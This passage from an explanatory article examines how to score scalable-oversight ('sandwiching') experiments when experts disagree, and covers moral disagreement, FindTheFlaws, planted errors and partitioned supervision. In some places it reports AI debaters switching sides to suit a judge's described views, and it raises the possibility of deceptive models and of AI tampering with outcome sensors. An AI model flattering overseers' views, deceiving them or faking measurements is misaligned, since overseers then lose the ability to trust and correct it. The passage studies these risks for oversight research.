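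The predictions are also likely to be worst for people with unusual views. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. They measured each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently. On the oncology question, an expert who chose A would score 4/9 and one who chose B would score 6/9. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4.

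The researchers found no significant link between how many ratings a person had provided and how well the algorithms predicted them, so a lack of data doesn't seem to explain why people with unusual views were harder to predict. Carelessness could account for some of the effect, because a person who clicks at random will disagree with others and be hard to predict. The study was correlational and relied on the datasets' creators to screen out such people. Even so, the result is a reason not to let an AI supply the matched reference for overseers in a minority, who already fare worst under the other scoring rules.

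### Using more than one rule

Researchers can also score settled and contested questions by different rules. Ruiz and colleagues scored models against the majority answer on the settled questions about TikTok posts. For the contested ones, they compared the share of a model's runs that gave an answer with the share of people who gave it. One of their measures was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the two shares. If three of five people call a post intolerant and the model says so in every run, the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

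The ranking of the models depended on the type of question. Of three versions of the Qwen 2.5 VL model, the medium-sized one was the worst at recognising political posts, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.95 for the largest. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were political with the share of political posts the model found.) On intolerance, where people disagreed more, the medium-sized model came closest to the split in human judgments, with a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.20 for the largest (lower is better). This is one dataset of 300 posts, so the reversal may not be typical. But averaging the two kinds of score into one number would have hidden the reversal, and an oversight method could likewise help people with settled questions while making them one-sided on contested ones.

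### What an experimenter has to collect

Researchers need to record each expert's answer separately, along with who gave it, because they can compute a majority answer later but can't recover the individual answers from a published key. They also need to know which overseer gave which answer, or they couldn't tell whether method 2 had scored 20% or 100% against like-minded experts.

To build a matched reference, researchers need to measure the values of both experts and overseers before anyone sees the question or talks to the AI. For the cancer decision, they could describe the treatment's side effects to oncologists and overseers in the same words, then ask how much a month on the treatment would be worth compared with a comfortable month. The expert panel also has to be large enough to include people with each set of priorities. If one oncologist in ten shares an overseer's priorities,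 a panel of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them, which would leave that overseer without a reference.

The experts should also give reasons for their answers, because researchers can't tell from the answers alone who has made a mistake. Suppose all four oncologists who chose comfort care relied on an outdated survival figure. If the researchers exclude them, A is the only answer left. Method 2's score then falls from 100% to 60% under the rule that accepts any expert's answer. Its distance from the panel rises from 0 to 0.4, while method 1's falls from 0.4 to 0. This reverses the methods' ranking by distance, so researchers who already knew the overseers' answers could choose the winner by deciding whose reasons to reject.

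Experimenters should therefore decide in advance on a rule for excluding answers. The rule might exclude an answer if the reason for it depends on a claim that current medical guidelines contradict, or if the expert who gave the answer withdraws it after reading the other experts' reasons. It should never exclude an answer just because few experts gave it.

Having experts review each other's reasons takes a lot of work. In the dataset of sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues used, the four annotators made 7,732 judgements to review 1,933 explanations. For ten experts and 100 questions, a full review would take 10,000 judgements, though showing each distinct reason only once would reduce the number. The researchers would also have to hide how many experts had given each reason, or some experts might withdraw a sound answer just because they were outnumbered.

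## Can the design be used on moral and political questions?

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, readers argued in the comments about whether it could work for moral advice. One sceptic was fairly comfortable with using it for medicine, where a model does well enough if it gives the advice a good doctor would. But the sceptic said experts disagree on moral questions, such as how much of your income to give to charity and whether researchers should deliberately infect volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines.

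### The abortion objection

The sceptic imagined crowdworkers who oppose abortion on average and experts who support the right to it. In a successful sandwiching experiment, the crowdworkers' feedback would train a model to give the experts' answers, and the crowdworkers would be unlikely to call that good supervision. If researchers then used the same method with the experts as overseers, the resulting model might favour legalising infanticide. The sceptic asked whether the experts could then object, or whether everyone would have to accept this as peak performance.

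The first half of the example contains an argument:

1. Crowdworkers and experts can disagree about abortion without either group being mistaken.
2. A sandwiching experiment counts any difference from the experts as a failure of supervision.
3. So it will sometimes report a failure when nobody has made a mistake.

The second premise is true of the design as Cotra described it, so the argument depends on the first, which philosophers dispute.

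The infanticide case doesn't need that premise. If the experts may reject a conclusion because it offends their values, the crowdworkers should presumably be able to reject the experts' conclusion for the same reason. If nobody may object, researchers have to trust the method when no better judges remain. The case does assume that the method keeps pushing people in the same direction. Teaching people facts about pregnancy might change the crowdworkers' minds but not those of experts who already know the facts. But if the method did produce a shocking conclusion, researchers would struggle to tell a moral insight from a fault in the method, because they would have no independent test like the games that AlphaGo Zero won with its strange moves.

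Medicine differs less from moral and political questions than the sceptic suggested, since the physicians in HealthBench often disagreed too. But the physicians presumably all wanted the patient to get better, whereas the two sides on abortion disagree about what to protect.

### Two replies

Cotra replied that the dividing line is whether the people evaluating the work have trouble telling what is going on, not whether the question is a moral one. For both moral and medical advice, she would start by training on human feedback and then try sandwiching, though she wasn't sure it would work.

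Her reply is right about much of what people call moral advice. Whether to infect volunteers in a vaccine trial depends partly on how likely they are to die and how many months the trial would save. An overseer with no training in epidemiology could easily accept bad figures from a model, and an epidemiologist could catch them. A sandwiching experiment on that part of the question would be no more unusual than one on health advice.

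But the design also needs a group that can judge the work better than the overseers can. Two people may agree on every figure and still disagree about whether it is wrong to infect healthy people for the benefit of others. Both understand the situation, and it isn't clear which of them researchers should treat as the expert. Cotra's criterion explains why moral advice can be hard to supervise, but it doesn't show that anyone is qualified to check the supervision.

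Another reader thought the sceptic exaggerated the importance of contested questions, because most human values are so obvious that people seldom state them. For example, someone who asks an AI to design a fusion power plant also wants a design that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, but may not think to say so. This reader said that an AI that struggles only with the moral questions people argue about has already got most human values right. The reader also thought that aligning an AI with one person picked at random would probably turn out reasonably well.

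People plausibly share most of their values, which is a good reason to start with tasks on which they agree, but it doesn't show that sandwiching works for abortion. Picking one person at random would also impose that person's view of abortion on everyone else, which many people would consider a serious political wrong even if the AI were otherwise safe.

The same reader gave a more useful example for designing experiments. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not how to write one, while a lawyer knows contract law but not what the owner wants. The lawyer plays the part of the AI, and a second business owner, who also knows contract law, is the expert. The experiment tests whether the first owner and the lawyer can produce as good a contract as the second owner would, and nobody has to decide whether the owner's aims are good.

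This is a matched reference, and it could work for moral advice too. A person who wants to avoid foods that involve cruelty, but knows little about farming, could ask an AI what to buy. Someone with the same aim who has studied farming could then judge the AI's shopping list. The reader, though, gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the general problem across different subjects without major conceptual progress.

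People have long asked whether someone must be mistaken when people disagree about abortion. Moral questions may have correct answers that experts are more likely to know, or correct answers but no agreed way to recognise the experts. Two people may also be able to disagree without either being mistaken. A sandwiching experiment would measure something different in each case.

### Right answers that nobody can prove

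Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself show that a question has no correct answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends this point about law in *No Right Answer?* (1978). He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and so are the legislators who passed the statute. Dworkin argues that the question may still have a right answer.

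Dworkin's main target is the *demonstrability thesis*, which holds that a proposition can't be true if people who know all the physical facts, and all the facts about what people do and think, could still reasonably disagree about it. He replies that this follows only if no other kinds of fact exist. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks, for instance, then there are also moral facts, and one of them might make a legal claim true.

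Dworkin compares law to a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, a statement about David is true only if Dickens's words imply it, so many questions about him have no answer. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it explains David's behaviour better than its denial does. Players will often disagree, but they can give reasons, and few interesting questions will lack an answer. The question of David's blood type would still have none, because nothing in the novel bears on it. Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. In his view, the right answer is the one supported by the best justification of settled law. How good a justification is depends on how well it fits that law and how good it is as political morality. He expects ties to be extremely rare in a developed legal system.

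H. L. A. Hart, whose view Dworkin opposed, thought judges have to use discretion when it is unclear whether a law applies. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs quotes him as saying that such cases don't have one uniquely correct answer, though they can have an answer that is a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

Even if Dworkin is right, researchers can't include an answer in an answer key if nobody can establish what it is. They could use the courts' decisions instead. Charlie Steiner suggested withholding some material from AI models trained on legal texts, such as all decisions on one topic or after a certain year, and called this a good situation for sandwiching. People without legal training could supervise a model on the missing topic, and researchers could compare the model's opinions with the judges'.

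Such an experiment would measure how well the overseers reproduced the courts' judgement. On Dworkin's theory, a court can be wrong and a dissenting judge right, so an overseer could lose a point for giving the correct answer. The score would still be useful, because a court's ruling is binding whether or not it is right.

Guest (2016) explains in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* that Dworkin's legal theory depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions, not just legal ones. Those questions would include how heavily a state should tax the rich. But outside the law, researchers have no court rulings to use as a reference.

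### Answers without recognised experts

The philosopher Sarah McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers, and she sees no objection in principle to deferring to someone who is better at finding them, but she thinks it is hard to know who that is. In *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert, she compares moral experts with weather apps. Anyone can check an app by going outside to see if it is raining, without knowing any meteorology. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, reach different moral conclusions, and people can only check which of them is more reliable by using their own moral judgement. The interviewers add that people with poor moral judgement will therefore tend to choose experts who share it, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still find a good guide.

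Disagreement among experts affects a sandwiching experiment before it begins, because researchers have to choose the experts. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* cites a survey in which 35% of tenured moral philosophers favoured deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results), 23% consequentialism, 12% virtue ethics and 30% something else. Two of these philosophers picked at random would agree between 19% and 28% of the time, depending on how much those who answered "something else" agree with each other. Tenured political philosophers split exactly 50/50 on whether justice requires equality. When experts are this divided, the choice of panel may determine which answer the experiment treats as correct.

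McGrath's distinction between two kinds of moral deference shows what researchers could still measure. In *impure* moral deference, a person accepts someone's moral opinion because that person knows more of the relevant facts. A student might believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each of them did. In *pure* moral deference, both people have the same facts, and one trusts the other's moral judgement. McGrath's example is a man to whom eating meat seems fine, but who believes it is wrong because his wife says so.

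Sandwiching can handle the first kind. Researchers could test whether students with an AI's help judge historical crimes as a historian would. They could also test the students' knowledge of those crimes separately, to check that it explained the improvement. To test the second kind, researchers would need moral experts whom both sides accept.

There may be no moral experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that deferring on moral questions seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an *epistemic peer*, someone no more likely to be right than oneself. If moral philosophers and crowdworkers are peers in this sense, a sandwiching experiment on moral questions would have no experts to recruit.

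That conclusion may be too sweeping. Sherman (2014) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can reasonably consider themselves better placed on those issues than their opponents. McGrath herself thinks that identifying moral experts is harder than identifying other experts, but not impossible. For example, if moral theorists all came to agree after some breakthrough, people might have more reason to trust them. Researchers could therefore make a case for particular experts on particular issues, but they would have to make it before the experiment, and people who disagreed with those experts would probably reject it.

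If the people on both sides are peers, the best answer may also be missing from the options. *Conciliationism* is the view that people who find their peers split roughly evenly on a question should usually suspend judgement. For example, if two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $35 while the other gets $40, the view implies that both should stop trusting their answers until they have checked. Many philosophers reject conciliationism, and applying it to abortion is more controversial than applying it to restaurant bills. But if it is right, an overseer who answers "I don't know" to an evenly contested moral question may be the most reasonable person in the experiment, and a yes-or-no answer key would mark that overseer wrong whichever side wrote the key.

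### Disagreement without fault

The sceptic's premise was stronger than McGrath's view because it allowed that neither side is mistaken. Max Kölbel gave the standard definition of this idea in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). A disagreement is faultless if one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one of his examples, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully.

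There is a short proof that this can't happen. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something false, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

One response Kölbel considers is to insist that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which, but arguing about Matisse is different from arguing about how many people are in a room. Another is to say that Olivia only means that she prefers Matisse, in which case she and Felicity don't disagree. Kölbel objects that a person can later decide that Matisse wasn't better while knowing that they preferred him at the time.

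His own solution changes the last step of the proof to say that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. On some topics people can have different perspectives, so Olivia and Felicity may both be right by the standards that apply to them. If they disagreed about the number of chairs in a room, a difference in perspective couldn't make them both right.

Kölbel lists moral value as a possible topic for faultless disagreement, but he argues mainly from taste, where the idea is most convincing. McGrath points out that people who think abortion is wrong try to make it illegal, and that people don't behave this way about matters of opinion. For example, people who dislike sardines rarely try to ban them. This is evidence that people treat morality as objective, although they could all be wrong.

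"Without fault" can also mean something weaker. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) defends the view that a disagreement is faultless when both sides formed their beliefs as they should have, though one side may believe something false. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that even someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept faultlessness in a similar sense. If the sceptic meant only that neither crowdworkers nor experts had reasoned badly, the abortion question could still have one correct answer, and McGrath's problem of finding out who knows it would remain.

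The usual score, the share of the gap closed, doesn't make sense for the part of a disagreement that is faultless in Kölbel's stronger sense. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its mind. Overseers would therefore score higher for adopting the experts' opinion when they had no rational obligation to do so. The paper presents its conclusion as a problem for relativists like Kölbel, because we normally expect that learning of a disagreement should at least sometimes make people reconsider.

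However, Kölbel claims only that some disagreements on a topic are faultless. His character Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but if Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he may change his mind when he sees a photograph. Overseers can make similar mistakes about abortion. Someone who thinks abortion becomes wrong once a fetus can feel pain needs to know when that happens, and a doctor who shares that moral view could judge whether an AI had helped that person find out.

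Researchers therefore don't have to settle whether these questions have correct answers before they run an experiment. A matched reference is the best choice both if disagreement is faultless and if there are correct answers but no recognised experts. A perfect score would mean that the overseer gives the same answers as a well-informed expert with the same values. That leaves nothing to correct if disagreement is faultless, but if there is a correct answer, the two may share a moral error that the experiment can't detect.

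### AI debates on subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues used subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), but avoided them in their 2026 debate experiment. In the 2025 study, they wanted to test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They pointed out that a debater assigned the wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer. So they measured what AI models believed, in the limited sense of which answers the models consistently gave, and then had the models argue for and against those beliefs.

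The researchers began with 300 questions, including 250 moral or causal scenarios and 50 contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. The models then debated each other over three rounds, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which position was right.

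The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, so they couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy and instead measured persuasiveness by how often each debater won. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the writer believed, it rated those against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. The results could also differ because a different judge assessed quality and looked at single arguments, not whole debates.

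The researchers conclude that their results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is weak, because many of the questions were one-sided. In one, a judge is offered a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In another, a personal trainer can claim to have more certifications than they do. The models seem to have mostly agreed on such questions, so the side they believed was usually the easier one to defend. The debate judge chose the same position in 78% to 86% of its verdicts on a question, depending on the format, even though the debaters swapped sides. If a judge picked the popular side 85% of the time regardless of the arguments, a model that shared the popular view would win 85% of its debates when defending its belief and 15% when opposing it, even if its beliefs had no effect on how well it argued.

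A better test would use questions that the models disagree on. If belief itself makes a model persuasive, a model that believes the answer is yes should argue for yes better than an equally able model that believes the answer is no.

The one-sided questions also show that some moral questions aren't contested. Almost everybody would say that the judge should refuse the bribe, so the researchers could have used that as a reference answer and measured accuracy on questions like it. For contested questions, win rates are a poor substitute for accuracy because they can depend on speaking order, which has no bearing on whether a moral position is better. When the two debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six model pairings.

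The study wasn't a sandwiching experiment, since it had no human overseers and no experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the debaters knew little that the judge didn't. But one result matters for anyone planning such an experiment on moral questions. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and told it that the judge was someone likely to reject its own view, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would favour, and did so far less often when they had no description of the judge.

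If an overseer reveals their values to an AI, it may argue for what they already think. This could even raise the overseer's score when their answers are compared with those of experts who share their values, because the AI would steer them towards the answer that people with those values usually give, whether or not they had learned anything. Researchers need to know the overseers' values to choose the right experts, but they should keep that information from the AI unless they are testing an oversight method that depends on it.

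## What can be tested without an answer key?

Researchers can test whether an overseer did well without an answer key. They can have experts grade the work, compare it with what the user wanted, plant errors for the overseer to find, or wait to see how things turn out. They can also estimate accuracy using specialists who don't know the right answer but can tell that a particular option is wrong. Each design still relies on some of the assumptions behind an answer key, but not all of them.

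### Experts grade open-ended work

To run Cotra's economics example, economists could train one model to write long answers, while people who know very little economics train another with an oversight method. A separate group of economists then grades pairs of answers, one from each model, without knowing which is which. For each pair, they pick the better answer or call it a tie. The non-experts get no help from any of the economists, as the protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* requires. If the graders prefer the two models equally often, the non-experts have probably supervised theirs about as well as the economists did.

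Ten economists could write ten different good essays on why a city's rents have risen without undermining the comparison, but economists who read the same two essays must usually agree on which is better. If half of them prefer a short essay built around a simple model and the other half prefer history and data, the result will depend on whom the researchers recruit. Researchers can check how often experts agree by having several of them grade the same pairs.

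An even split between the two models can also mislead. The answers may be equally good, but the graders may instead have opposite standards or be unable to tell good economics from bad. Letting them declare a tie helps identify the first case. To check for the last, researchers could include some pairs in which one answer contains a serious mistake. If the graders miss it, their other verdicts are weak evidence about which model is better.

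Experts seem to share a standard for judging most sentences in a long answer, but by no means all. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had language models write 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban grammar. At least two experts then checked every sentence for anything illogical, untrue or misleading. The two reviewers agreed on whether a sentence had a problem 84% of the time for Lojban and 80% for surgery, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.66 and 0.58. Among the three lawyers who reviewed each legal argument, kappa was 0.52. Agreement on whole essays could well be lower, because grading an essay also involves weighing its strengths against its weaknesses.

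The Lojban questions show that people can rank answers while disputing whether any of them is correct. Each question asked which of two sentences was grammatical. One reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both sentences broke certain rules of construction. The other reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. This reviewer still considered the official answers clearly better than the alternatives.

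Medicine was harder. Clinicians answered 319 questions from a US-based exam, mostly chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. They could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but on 97 questions neither of the two clinicians answering matched the answer key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions were too difficult, the key was wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians had followed British practice where the exam assumed American practice. If British and American doctors graded the same health advice, some of their disagreement could come from their training in different medical systems.

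Knowing where an answer came from may also influence graders. The researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on the last 170 medical questions. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the earlier questions but only 58% of the later ones. This is weak evidence, because the rate hardly changed for the clinicians who gave the second opinion, and the two sets of questions were different. It is still a good reason to hide from graders who supervised which model.

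Grading by experts still assumes that the experts share a ranking of answers and apply it well. Experts are harder to fool than non-experts, but if they don't notice that a model's work only looks good, the experiment will count that work as a success.

### The user's own intent

In the contract example from the discussion of Cotra's post, a business owner and a lawyer try to write as good a contract as a second owner who has the same aims and also knows contract law. The reader who proposed the example expected the second owner to write a much better contract than the pair, even though people have had this problem for centuries. The reader had seen the same thing in software, where a product designer who could code did far better than one who had to explain the product to an engineer.

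Another reader was more hopeful about AI. An owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert owner. Most businesses can't afford that, but a very large team of simulated copies of the owner might do equally well.

Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this with plans for websites. They based 37 test cases on real websites and had a language model write a requirements document for each, listing what the site should do. This document represented the user's intent. The user began by asking for something vague, such as a recipe-sharing platform. Under the new oversight method, an AI split the project into small topics and asked the user to choose or rank options for each one. The user could also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The AI used the answers to decide what to ask next, then wrote its own requirements document. An evaluator checked how many of the original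 requirements the AI's document met.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions (% of requirements met) | Free conversation (%) | Structured questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 54%. That figure is for Gemini, which scored 35.9% with a free conversation and 55.4% with the new method. It looks large partly because Gemini did worse with a free conversation than with no questions at all. Compared with asking no questions, the new method gained 19 percentage points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini and 2 for Claude.

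Language models simulated nearly all the participants. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and could see the full requirements document, while Qwen3-235B played the expert evaluator. One real non-expert worked through 10 cases with GPT-5, and the plans improved as this person answered more questions. In one case, the AI suggested replying "use recommended" when unsure, and the person did so for two of the three questions. A user who does this often lets the AI choose the aims it is supposed to learn from the user.

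The experiment also had no equivalent of the second owner. Nobody measured how well an expert with the same intent would have steered the model, so the top of the scale is unknown. If the top is a perfect score, structured questions closed 34% of the gap left by free conversation for GPT-5, 30% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. But even an expert may be unable to reach a perfect score, because a written intent leaves many choices open. When human annotators read the same requirements document and answered the AI's next question on the user's behalf, they agreed only 72% of the time.

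Another weakness is that the scoring formula counts the requirements a plan meets but deducts nothing for features nobody wanted, so a plan that included every feature a website could have would score very well.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an AI to ask better questions. When the only feedback was how often the simulated user answered "don't care", the average score rose from 61.6% to 62.9%. When they added feedback from the evaluator, it rose to 65.9%. Only the smaller gain fits Cotra's rule that experts must stay out of the training. The larger gain relied on an evaluator that had access to the intended document, and a real user's intent usually isn't written down.

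If a plan is judged by what the user intended, nobody has to decide whether a recipe site is a good idea, or which of many good designs is best. There can still be a correct answer about whether the plan should include a login page, because that depends on what the user wants. The experimental design assumes that the user wants something definite before the conversation starts and that the researchers have described it accurately. Researchers can easily arrange this by handing the user a document, but real business owners often find out what they want from a contract while they are negotiating it.

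### Finding the actual error

An overseer who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless typo has reached the right verdict without understanding what is wrong. Most oversight experiments would score this as correct. *FindTheFlaws* is a collection of datasets that can detect such cases, because it includes long solutions with experts' notes on where or why the flawed ones fail.

The collection covers medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. The medical answers contain GPT-4's own errors. For the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised 165 of the 198 drafts. The experts aimed for errors that would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. For the programs, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug, and the researchers kept only the versions that failed the original tests.

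A judge has to say whether a solution is correct and, if not, what is wrong with it. In the researchers' own tests, the judges were language models, and a Claude model was used to check whether the judges' explanations matched the experts' notes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reported results for newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in the conference version of the paper. The table gives the best model's result for each task. Verdicts are scored by F1, with correct solutions as the positive class.

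| Material | Items | Verdict, best model (F1) | Verdict, experts (F1) | Error identified, best model (%) | Error identified, experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 222 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.80 | – | 69.1 | 78.5* |
| Mathematics and science theorems | 190 | 0.87 | – | 87.4 | 90.5* |
| Programs | 633 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 929 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
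| Arguments about programs: right verdict, wrong reasons | 294 | – | – | 40.1 | 26.4 |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 396 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 81.9 | 58.7 |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 1,047 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 1,813 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 81.9 | 84.6 |

For the tests marked with an asterisk, the figures are for o3 when it could see the correct solution next to the flawed one. No experts took those tests. Half of the science solutions are correct, so a judge who accepted all of them would already get a verdict F1 of 0.67.

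The earlier tests show most clearly why the second question matters. On the science solutions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at verdicts, with F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.70. But Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the first error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini and 65% for Claude. Since o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, at least a third of its correct rejections didn't identify the first error. Some of these misses may be disagreements about which step counts as the first error, since o3 matched the experts only 78.5% of the time even when given the correct solution.

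The hardest arguments to assess reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of them, while human programmers did so for 26%. Recchia and colleagues noticed that both models and people often missed subtle errors in these arguments, and suggest that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is wrong. The programmers may also have scored low because these arguments have several flaws and each programmer mentioned a different one.

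*FindTheFlaws* still relies on an answer key when it is used to test verdicts. In the medical set, it relies on the key even more than it seems to, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of their two clinicians agreed with the exam's official answer. The clinicians could therefore get a question dropped but could never overrule the key. Asking for the actual error also assumes that experts would describe it in much the same way.

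Researchers could use planted flaws where an answer key is impossible. A news story has many good summaries, but any summary that reports a resignation that never happened is wrong. Researchers could insert a false sentence like this into an otherwise good summary and see whether an oversight method helps people find it. They would need to know only that the sentence is false, not which summary is best. But this measures only how well overseers catch errors that somebody thought of planting, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive AI might make different ones.

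A full sandwiching experiment would still need overseers who are worse than the model and a model that is worse than the reference. On the medical answers, the best model did far better than the clinician it was compared with, so clinicians couldn't serve as the reference. Recchia and colleagues suggest using a weak language model as the overseer, a middling one as the system it oversees, and the experts' labels as the reference.

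### Assisted experts and later outcomes

In the appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra considered what to do when a model is better than every expert, such as one that picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts. One of her ideas was to have top analysts train one copy of the model and ordinary people train another, with both groups using the best available assistants and methods for breaking up the problem. If the oversight method works, it shouldn't matter much who uses it, so the two copies should behave similarly.

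This test needs no reference answer, since it only measures whether two groups reach the same conclusions. If they don't, at least one of them has probably failed to get the best out of the model (unless they wanted different things, such as safe investments and risky ones). Agreement is much weaker evidence of success because both groups used the same tools. Suppose the assistant that summarises company reports leaves out debts. The analysts and the ordinary people will then both approve of companies that are about to go bankrupt, and the experiment will appear to have succeeded.

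Relying on the same assistant can make two groups agree much more often without making either more accurate. Suppose the groups answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If both instead repeat the answers of an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they agree on every question, but each group is still right only 80% of the time.

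To look for shared bias, researchers could give the groups assistants from different developers, although these may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. They could also plant false claims in the assistants' summaries and count how many each group catches. A third option is to record what the analysts thought before they had any help. If ordinary people moved towards those views, they may have learned something. If the analysts dropped their own views and adopted the assistant's, the assistant either corrected them or misled them, and the researchers should find out which before counting the agreement as a success.

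Cotra also suggests comparing the model with one trained in hindsight on a year of share prices. This would reveal the missing debts, because investors lose money when a company goes bankrupt, however many people approved of it. The comparison reintroduces a correct answer for each question, but nobody has to know it during the experiment.

Later outcomes are noisy, though. Suppose a good oversight method helps people pick stocks that beat the market 55% of the time, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Someone who guesses 100 times has an 18% chance of getting at least 55 right. With 400 guesses, the chance of getting at least 55% right is about 3%. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so researchers would need even more picks. For many decisions, they would also see only the outcome of the option chosen. If a patient has an operation and recovers, nobody finds out what would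 have happened without it.

Cotra was wary of relying on outcomes for a different reason. She thought AI systems might eventually be able to tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure results. An AI trained to produce good outcomes could then learn to fake the readings instead. She therefore wanted to use outcomes mainly to check whether methods for improving human judgement work, rather than to train superhuman models. This check requires that researchers can measure the outcome honestly and that it is the one they care about. A one-year rise in a share price, for instance, is weak evidence that the company was a good twenty-year investment.

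### Specialists who can only rule options out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, worked out how to estimate a model's accuracy from answers that only rule something out.

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to the field of a different specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have an ordinary reference answer. If the specialist says no, they know only that this option is wrong.

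Let A be the model's accuracy and m the rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option, counting only questions where the specialist said no. The model is wrong on a share 1 − A of these questions. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore:

A = 1 − (K − 1)m

If a model choosing among four options picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. With q at 90%, this also gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Researchers could score an overseer's answers in the same way.

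However, a label that only rules out one option carries less information than an ordinary label. Researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them for an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues came close to the second case when they had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, ruled-out options gave an accuracy estimate of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%.

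The method worked better on questions with fewer options. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-5 nano scored 92.7% on the full answer key, and three estimates, each from 300 ruled-out options, also averaged 92.7%. On GPQA, estimates from 120 ruled-out options averaged 59.2%, compared with 59.5% on the full key, but a single estimate had a standard error of about 9 points. Researchers can reduce the error by combining these estimates with the answers that specialists confirmed.

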